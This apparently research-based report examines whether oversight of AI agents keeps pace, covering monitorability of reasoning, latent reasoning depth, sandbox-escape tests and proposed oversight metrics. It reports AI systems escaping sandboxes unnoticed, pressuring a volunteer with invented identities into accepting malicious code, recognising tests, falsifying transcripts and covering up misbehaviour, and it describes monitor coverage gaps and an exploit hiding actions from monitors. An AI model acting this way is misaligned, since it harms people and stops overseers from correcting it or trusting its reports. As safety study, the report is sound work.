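| Chain of thought | Models write down much of their complex reasoning | Models solve harder problems without writing, or get past the AI systems that read their reasoning |
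| Actions | Harmful actions look harmful | Tasks become too complex for a monitor to tell harmful steps from ordinary ones |
| Evaluations | Models have limited ability to game tests | Models recognize tests and change their behaviour |
| Memory and architecture | Systems store memories and exchange messages as text | Systems store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights between sessions |
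| Internal activity | People can interpret the concepts a model uses | Those concepts drift during training or have no human equivalent |

The fourth row matters for investigations as well as monitoring. Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face largely because OpenAI's agents had left each other messages in text. If the agents had exchanged internal states instead, nobody could have read the record directly.

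Taylor explains that the report rates each pathway for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the pathway reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. Severity is the damage to one source of evidence, and the top rating means the pathway would substantially compromise that source and leave no clear fallback. The ratings don't cover AI systems far beyond human ability.

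Some developments that could weaken oversight, such as models recognizing tests, are already visible. Others are uncertain but would do more damage. For example, AISI says that an architecture that let models reason in hidden internal states would severely weaken current monitoring.

No single pathway is certain, so the overall forecast depends on how likely they are to occur together. Suppose two pathways each have a 60% chance of occurring. If they are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one occurs and a 36% chance that both do. If they share a cause and always occur together, both figures are 60%. Shared causes make it more likely that oversight is unharmed, but also more likely that a developer loses two sources of evidence at once. Taylor wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods would fail for the same reasons.

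### Whether readable reasoning will last

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning, which takes place entirely in a model's internal state, will replace the written reasoning that people can read today.

The case for switching to latent reasoning, also called neuralese, starts from how little information text carries. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal state of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 131,000 bits. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argues that it would be strange if the best language for such machines were one built from human speech sounds. It also suggests that text's limited capacity might help, because early layers that don't have to handle everything the last layers worked out can specialize in basic tasks such as parsing grammar.

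Models that reason in text have so far been more efficient to train. A standard transformer can learn from every token of a document at once, but a model that passes hidden results from one token to the next has to work through the document in order. This is a heavy disadvantage if a developer spends most of its computing power on pretraining, but it shrinks as more goes to later stages of training. So the disagreement is partly about how developers will divide computing power between these stages.

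Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to track the change. Its measure is the longest chain of calculations that a system can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard transformer, this depth is roughly

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

where width is the number of values in the internal state for each token, length is the number of tokens the model is handling, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072 has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Doubling the width adds only 400. A long chain of thought doesn't add to the depth of each step, because every written token interrupts the hidden chain. But if the same model took 1,000 latent steps in a row, its depth would be 8.6 million.

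No open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth in open models has not grown much in recent years. This is evidence that the feared switch has not happened in open models. Depth figures for closed models are not public, but Redwood Research would be surprised if any exceeded 34,000. It wants developers to disclose these figures. Developers could calculate a model's depth before training it, while they can still choose another design.

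A model could become harder to monitor even if its depth stayed the same, because depth doesn't measure whether ordinary training has made the model's written reasoning less informative. By December, AISI had evidence that monitoring was getting harder in practice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties AISI had tracked since May were weakening, some faster than expected.

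One such property is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. No model AISI had tested before had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

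The cause of Astra's change is unclear. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant cause. If so, the distinction between today's models and latent reasoners may be gradual.

### Actions as the minimum

If a model's written reasoning becomes less useful, a developer can still watch what its agents do. It can also add control protocols, which block suspicious actions, undo them or make the model try again. The experts disagreed about whether these measures would be enough to prevent harm. The answer determines whether a developer needs strong evidence of a model's good intentions before deploying it, and the audits that would supply that evidence are also under pressure.

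Monitoring a model's actions rather than its reasoning is reasonable because a model has to act to cause most kinds of damage, and a monitor that ignores the reasoning can't be misled by a false justification in it. But the monitor must then recognize a harmful action without knowing what it is for.

AISI's December tests support both sides. The models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. For the newest model AISI tested, which it identified only by the codename DERWENT, the figure was 32%.

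These figures leave out the runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, even though AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. This lower figure is a better guide to what the model would do when told to escape, but the figure that excludes refusals better shows what an equally able, more willing model could do.

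Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. This suggests that a stronger sandbox stops some attempts and forces the rest to take steps that are easier to notice. The result is therefore stronger evidence against monitoring actions in a poorly secured environment than against monitoring them in general. AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

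### Misbehaviour in simulations

A third disagreement was about honeypots. A sceptic can dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model knew the scenario wasn't real, or a good one by arguing that it knew it was being watched. On that view, developers can learn hardly anything from a honeypot about how a model will behave in deployment.

AISI's incident in July weakened the first half of the argument. The agent, Claude Mythos 5, had invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent had decided this real person was a simulated character. A model that attacks only when it believes its target is simulated can therefore still attack a real person.

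The mistake reflected a bias towards concluding that the volunteer was simulated. When asked whether the volunteer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for doubting it. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which any human programmer who uses such an assistant might have. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the volunteer was simulated. Some models also write during ordinary use that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has correctly said that the test isn't real.

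The argument by Järviniemi and colleagues gives much less support to results in which a model behaves well. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks when they replayed the incident, but it also seemed more aware that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that show this awareness generally don't attack. GPT-6 Astra recognized the simulation so often that they excluded the model from this part of the study.

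### What a model says and what it does

Developers could also train models to help oversee themselves. One early method trains a model to report its own misconduct. Many of the experts AISI interviewed thought such training could become a central part of oversight if developers put enough effort into it. The experts disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use. A model capable enough to recognize a test may also recognize training, and could be honest only during training.

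The Mythos 5 investigation tested something close to this. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary the model wrote of its work just before it submitted the malicious code, and added information suggesting that the volunteer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the situation.

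After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs with a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this mismatch depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the volunteer was real, the evidence for a mismatch was clear in just three models.

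One possible explanation is that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confirm this without detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. The result still shows the risk of judging whether training has made a model honest by interviewing it. Such interviews could still be useful, because the model's answers were often right when its actions were wrong. Before a risky step, a developer could ask a separate copy of the model whether the step is acceptable and stop the agent if the copy objects.

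Applying such training to everything developers can observe could also teach a model to hide its intentions. Taylor therefore recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so they can serve as an independent check. These sources should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones used in training.

### Interpretability as a fallback

If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, researchers will have to look inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. For years the team mainly tried to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Complete explanations have proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately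 or within 6 to 18 months.

A team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment. Two leading teams no longer count on fully understanding models in time for the safety decisions that developers face now.

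The less ambitious tools have improved. In May, AISI still described methods more advanced than simple probes as experimental. By December, Lindsey was reporting that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving workable, and that such tools were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. Investigators also use interpretability to work out what a model was "thinking" during an incident. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In auditing games, white-box tools have often helped least with the models that were hardest to audit.

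If a developer translates a model's internal states into text and strongly optimizes that text to preserve information, the words could become a code whose real meaning differs from what a person would take from them. Redwood Research therefore does not count such text as readable in its depth measure.

### How much weight the forecast can bear

Interviews are a good way to find out how oversight might fail, because a single expert can point out a pathway that everyone else has missed, and others can check the reasoning. Interviews are much weaker evidence that the chance of a given failure is 55–75%. AISI reached that range by its own judgement rather than by a vote.

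Expert forecasts also depend on who is asked. People who study oversight for a living may be more inclined than most to think it fragile, while people who work for developers may have reasons to defend current methods. Many of these experts know the same experiments and read each other's papers. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, also warns of an evaluation gap, but agreement between two reviews of overlapping literature adds less evidence than a new measurement would.

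AISI's December results are such a measurement, and the first check on the May forecast. They come from the same institute and lead author as the forecast, and that author had already decided which properties were worth tracking. Some independent support comes from two developers, neither of which had an obvious interest in making its new model look harder to oversee. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

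Seven months is too short to establish a track record, and the forecast is hard to score. It applies only if nobody intervenes effectively, so it would not be wrong if developers acted on it and oversight held up. Its deadline is also not a calendar date but the point when AI has fully automated AI research. A pathway that reaches its predicted severity before then counts as a success immediately, while the others can't be counted as failures until that point. Early scores will therefore make the forecast look more accurate than it may turn out to be.

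## Indicators of whether oversight is adequate

A company's assurance that its oversight is adequate is hard to check, as is a forecast that gives no date. Both would be easier to check if people agreed in advance what to measure, how often to measure it, and which results would count against the claim.

### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator of oversight tracks the gap between how much work AI agents do and how much of it is overseen. The share of agents' changes that someone reviews tracks this gap better than the number of hours spent reviewing. If a company's staff spent 30% more hours reviewing agents' work this year, but the agents produced three times as much work, the gap has probably grown.

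An indicator should also be hard to game. The share reviewed is not, because a manager can raise it overnight by telling reviewers to approve everything at a glance. Outsiders should be able to check the figure, for instance by drawing a random sample from the logs. The company should state in advance the level at which it will act and what it will do.

The existing triggers of this kind mostly concern capability. According to Chan and colleagues, a model reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's early-warning threshold concerns the pace of progress. Crossing either threshold would show that more oversight is needed, but not whether the company is providing it.

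*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends observable triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. An oversight trigger could be just as concrete. For example, if staff review fewer than 95% of AI agents' changes to security systems for two weeks running, the agents could lose permission to make such changes without approval.

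A trigger also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Even after METR's review, it was unclear whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. A company that acts only when it is sure it has crossed the threshold will act later if its measurements are poor. Requiring it to show that it is still below the threshold gives it a reason to measure well.

Developers do respond to bad news even when no preset trigger requires them to. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. But by then agents had already broken into other organisations' systems.

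### Why no single number will do

Capability is measured in hours of human work or points on an index, while oversight is measured in the share of activity covered, the number of staff and the days of testing. These units can't be converted into one another, so if agents can complete tasks twice as long as before and a company doubles its number of reviewers, those two facts don't show whether its oversight has kept up.

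A combined index would need weights, and the choice of weights could determine whether the index rises or falls. Suppose that a monitor's catch rate rises from 80% to 90% while the share of activity it reads falls from 90% to 60%. An equally weighted average falls from 85 to 75, but if the catch rate counts four times as much as coverage, the average rises from 82 to 84. The right way to combine these two figures is to multiply them, which shows that the monitor now catches 54% of all harmful actions, down from 72%. However, there is no such formula for combining a catch rate with days of outside testing.

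Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. More use of AI in high-stakes decisions may be harmless if the AI is reliable, as may more defects in its work if nothing important depends on it, but a rise in both is a reason for serious concern.

### The fourteen metrics

Ten of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose relate to oversight. The other four measure how far AI has automated research or how fast it is improving. The last column of the table combines what they reported in March 2026 with later disclosures by developers and outside evaluators.

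| Metric | Bearing on oversight | Feasibility | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on AI research tasks | None directly | High | Regular benchmark results |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Demand | Moderate | A few studies |
| 3. Catch rates in red-team exercises | Capacity | Low to moderate | Related experiments, summaries of outside exercises |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Demand | High | Results in system cards |
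| 5. Computing needed for a given performance | None directly | Moderate to high | Outside estimates |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Capacity | High | Some results from Anthropic |
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Demand and oversight achieved | Low to moderate | None cited |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Oversight achieved | Moderate | None cited |
| 9. Defects by level of review | Demand and oversight achieved | Low to moderate | None cited |
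| 10. Subversion incidents | Demand | Low to moderate | Individual incidents |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Capacity and oversight achieved | Moderate to high | Headcounts, partly, from sites such as LinkedIn |
| 12. How companies divide their computing | None directly | Moderate to high | Outside estimates based on spending |
| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | None directly | High | None cited |
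| 14. Lists of what agents may do | Demand | Moderate to high | None cited |

Companies mostly publish results about their models and little about what their staff do. Four of the metrics track how much oversight takes place, and outsiders can see only part of one, the headcount. Companies could provide some of the missing information, such as permission lists and the share of spending that goes to computing, by doing little more than compiling records they already keep.

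### Demand

To track subversion incidents, a company would record every case in which an AI system tried to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating a test result. Each record would include how the company detected the attempt, how much damage it could have done, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The last of these is often hard to judge, and a low count may only reflect poor detection.

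A permission list records which actions agents may take, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model, and what human approval each one needs. If agents gain permission to do more without review, demand for oversight probably rises, and the list shows this before anything has gone wrong. But the written rules may not match practice, for example if staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

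Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to the approval process for high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run. Staff would report whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation they adopted almost unchanged, and how they had checked its work. The survey would give evidence about both the demand for oversight and the oversight achieved. But staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations, and the answers could reveal the company's strategy. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly sensitive.

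### Capacity

To measure a red-team catch rate, researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a copy of a company's research environment and count how often the company's real safeguards detect it. The rate measures how well the safeguards detect sabotage, not how often agents would attempt it on their own. For results to be comparable over time, each test would have to keep the false-alarm rate and the attackers' budget the same. It would also have to use the newest model as the attacker, because a monitor that still catches last year's attacks may miss newer ones.

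None of the fourteen metrics directly covers the share of agents' activity that monitors read, but outsiders have begun to estimate it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an internal report that dealt mainly with this share and with whether agents could disable the monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that monitoring could cover an estimated 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic that reached its stronger models through another internal route.

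The second range leaves between 6% and 25% of that traffic uncovered, so the share that matters most is uncertain by a factor of four. If monitors caught 90% of the harmful actions they read, they would catch between 68% and 85% of all harmful actions on that route. This assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly across covered and uncovered traffic. Cross also reports an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions away from the monitors, and an agent trying to hide harmful actions would have reason to use it.

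Staff surveys are much easier to run. A company could ask staff whether AI helps them check work faster as well as produce it faster, and compare its safety teams' answers with those of other teams. But a single error can distort a small survey. In its May review of Anthropic's survey, METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. With 16 respondents, each answer accounts for about 6 percentage points.

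### Oversight achieved

Software could record how much of their time researchers spend reviewing AI's work. More review time may mean better oversight, but it may also mean the work has become harder to follow. The software also can't measure how carefully researchers review the work, and employees may object to it as an invasion of privacy.

Defects by level of review is the only one of the fourteen metrics that tracks the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight done. The company takes a random sample of what its agents produce, such as code changes, analyses of experiments or logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each item, it records whether a person reviewed it, how thoroughly, what defects turned up, how serious they were and when someone found them. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, the agents' work is getting worse and the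 need for oversight is rising.

Companies can define a defect in code fairly easily, but experts may disagree about whether a research analysis contains one. Humans and AI also produce much of the work together, so companies need a way to label who wrote what.

Imagine a company whose agents write 1,000 software changes a week in January. Its engineers can review 1,200 a week, so they review every change. By December, the agents write 4,000 changes a week. Better tools now let the engineers review 1,500, and they review that many. In both months, 2% of the changes contain a serious defect.

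unreviewed changes in December = 4,000 − 1,500 = 2,500

unreviewed defects in December = 2,500 × 0.02 = 50 a week

| Indicator | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Review capacity per week | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Reviews completed per week | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of changes with a defect | 2% | 2% |
| Share of changes reviewed | 100% | 37.5% |
| Defects in unreviewed changes per week | 0 | 50 |

A company that published only the first three rows would appear to have improved. The last two show that it has fallen far behind.

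Reviewers also miss some defects. If they catch 80% of the defects in the changes they read, 4 defects a week get through in January and 56 in December. To get back to 4 without more reviewing, the company would need to cut the agents' defect rate from 2% to about 0.14%. It could also review the riskiest changes first. If the 1,500 changes its engineers choose to review contain 60 of the 80 defects, only 20 go unreviewed.

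To estimate the figure of 50, the company would have to check some of the changes that nobody had reviewed. Suppose it examines 200 of them thoroughly and finds 4 defects. The 95% confidence interval for the defect rate runs from about 0.6% to 5%, or from 14 to 126 unreviewed defects a week. After ten weeks of this, with 40 defects in 2,000 changes, the range narrows to about 36 to 68 a week. The checks use up 200 reviews a week.

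### How far the tests lag behind

Other indicators measure delay, such as the number of months between a test's release and its saturation. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, lasted about 18 months. METR's enlarged time-horizon suite lasted only about four months, even though, according to Chan and colleagues, its designers had specifically meant it not to saturate.

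A test's lifespan depends partly on how hard it was at the start, so a trend in lifespans may only show that designers have become more or less ambitious. Comparing the lifespan with the time needed to build a replacement is more informative. If a test lasts six months and its replacement takes nine to build, evaluators will have no working test for three months out of every nine, even if they start on the replacement the day the old test comes out.

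The number of days of outside testing before release would be another simple measure, but nobody seems to publish it regularly. The few known cases don't form a trend, because the evaluators were doing different work. A usable series would give person-days, the level of access and the exact version tested.

It should also record when the company's staff began using the model widely, because a count of days before release does not measure the risk from internal use.

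Counting evaluations can also mislead. METR's list of model evaluations has nine entries for 2025 but only two for 2026, the latest in September. Over the same period, METR moved much of its effort to assessing whole companies, so the drop does not by itself show that outside testing collapsed.

### How far research lags behind

Academic research can fall behind by studying old models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this lag in *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They found 112,303 papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 in OpenAlex, a database of academic work. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 that tested named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

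For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the most capable model tested and compared its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test:

gap = ECI of the best available model − ECI of the best model tested

The median gap across the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). In the first quarter of 2026, the most common top model in these papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

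The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse in full state when testing took place. For the rest, the researchers generally assumed it took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among 746 papers that did state a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either most papers are published nearer a year than six months after testing, or those that state a date also tend to use newer models. The gap was positive and growing under every delay the researchers tried.

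They also cite a separate study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, which examined 11,628 medical records from the PubMed database and found that the lag between a model's release and a study's publication was widening too.

The gap in ECI points depends on both researchers' delay and the pace of AI progress, so it can widen even if researchers are no slower. For example, if they always test models that are a year behind the best, the gap is 10 points when the best models gain 10 points a year, and it grows to 15 if progress speeds up to 15 points a year. The gap is therefore a good way to judge whether published research is keeping up, but not whether researchers are to blame if it falls behind.

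Most of these papers examine whether AI is useful in a profession, not whether it is dangerous, so the gap is weak evidence about specialists such as METR, who sometimes test models before release. The gap matters more for regulators and professionals who rely on published research. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, and only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests on newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. They also did not find that papers with unfavourable conclusions used models that were further behind.

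### A scorecard

These measures could fit in a one-page table. Each row compares a measure with its own earlier values, because companies differ in size and in how they work.

| Indicator | Keeping pace | Falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Room at the top of capability tests | Evaluators have a harder test ready before models saturate the old one | Models saturate tests that have no replacement |
| Outside testing | Person-days and access grow as models take on longer tasks | Testing time stays the same or shrinks |
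| Share of agents' activity monitored | Steady or rising as activity grows | Falling or unknown |
| Red-team catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Holds up when the newest model attacks | Drops with each new model |
| Serious defects that escape review | Weekly number steady or falling | Weekly number rising, even if staff complete more reviews |
| Subversion incidents | An unchanged detector finds no more per run, and staff find them sooner | The rate rises, or outsiders find them first |
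| Agents' permissions | The company extends them after error rates have fallen | The company extends them without new evidence, or exceptions multiply |
| Reasoning that models leave unwritten | Models still write out their reasoning on hard problems | Models solve harder and harder problems without writing |
| Age of published research | The gap to the best models holds steady or narrows | The gap widens |

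A rating of "falling behind" in any row should trigger the action agreed for that row, regardless of the other ratings, so the rows should not be averaged. A missing figure should also count as "falling behind" unless the company gives a good reason for withholding it. Otherwise, companies would leave out their worst results.

Each row also needs a minimum level. A company that monitors 40% of its agents' activity every year counts as keeping pace in this table, but 40% may never have been enough.

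Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. At the current rate, the length of tasks that agents can finish grows about 1.8-fold between quarterly scorecards and tenfold between annual ones. Chan and colleagues note that many of their metrics record automation that has already happened. The rows on permissions and unwritten reasoning are the most likely to give warning before an incident, and AISI already tracks unwritten reasoning.

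### Gaming, secrecy and false precision

Once a measure has consequences, people will try to improve the number without improving what it measures. Pairing measures makes this harder. A company can review a larger share of changes by approving them carelessly, but its reviewers will then miss more of the defects that an outsider has planted in the queue. Publishing on a fixed schedule would stop companies from reporting only in good quarters. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data, since a company might understate its use of AI for fear of government intervention.

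The agents may distort the figures. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts in July, and in October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR argued for treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. A scorecard should therefore draw on records that agents can't edit.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. Bot Mutiny reports that METR, in its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's pace of research, acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

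But a scorecard requires companies to disclose less confidential information than a full assessment does. The share of changes that staff review doesn't reveal how many changes there were or what they did. A summary of agents' permissions reveals less than a detailed list, and a catch rate reveals less than a description of the attacks that succeeded. For the most sensitive figures, such as AI's part in major decisions, Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. These totals would show a general decline in oversight but could hide very weak oversight at one company.

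Each row could also become a claim for outsiders to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company verify or falsify its safety claims and report publicly. Cotra objected to talk of auditing because companies rarely make claims precise enough to test. A claim such as "Our monitors read at least 95% of agent activity last quarter" would be precise enough. Apollo Research adds that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on the company's decisions.

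Critics are right that many existing figures are falsely precise. Understanding AI quotes Rein's warning about METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With data this noisy, a scorecard should give ranges and allow "can't tell" as an answer, with a deadline for collecting enough data to replace it. The direction can be clear even when the level is uncertain. In the example of the company's software changes, the range of 36 to 68 unreviewed defects a week is wide, but even its low end is worse than zero.

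The scorecard has no row for a model's intentions, and better data would not supply one, because, as Cotra argues, nobody has a settled way to measure them. A company could do well on every row while running a model that was waiting for an unmonitored chance to misbehave.
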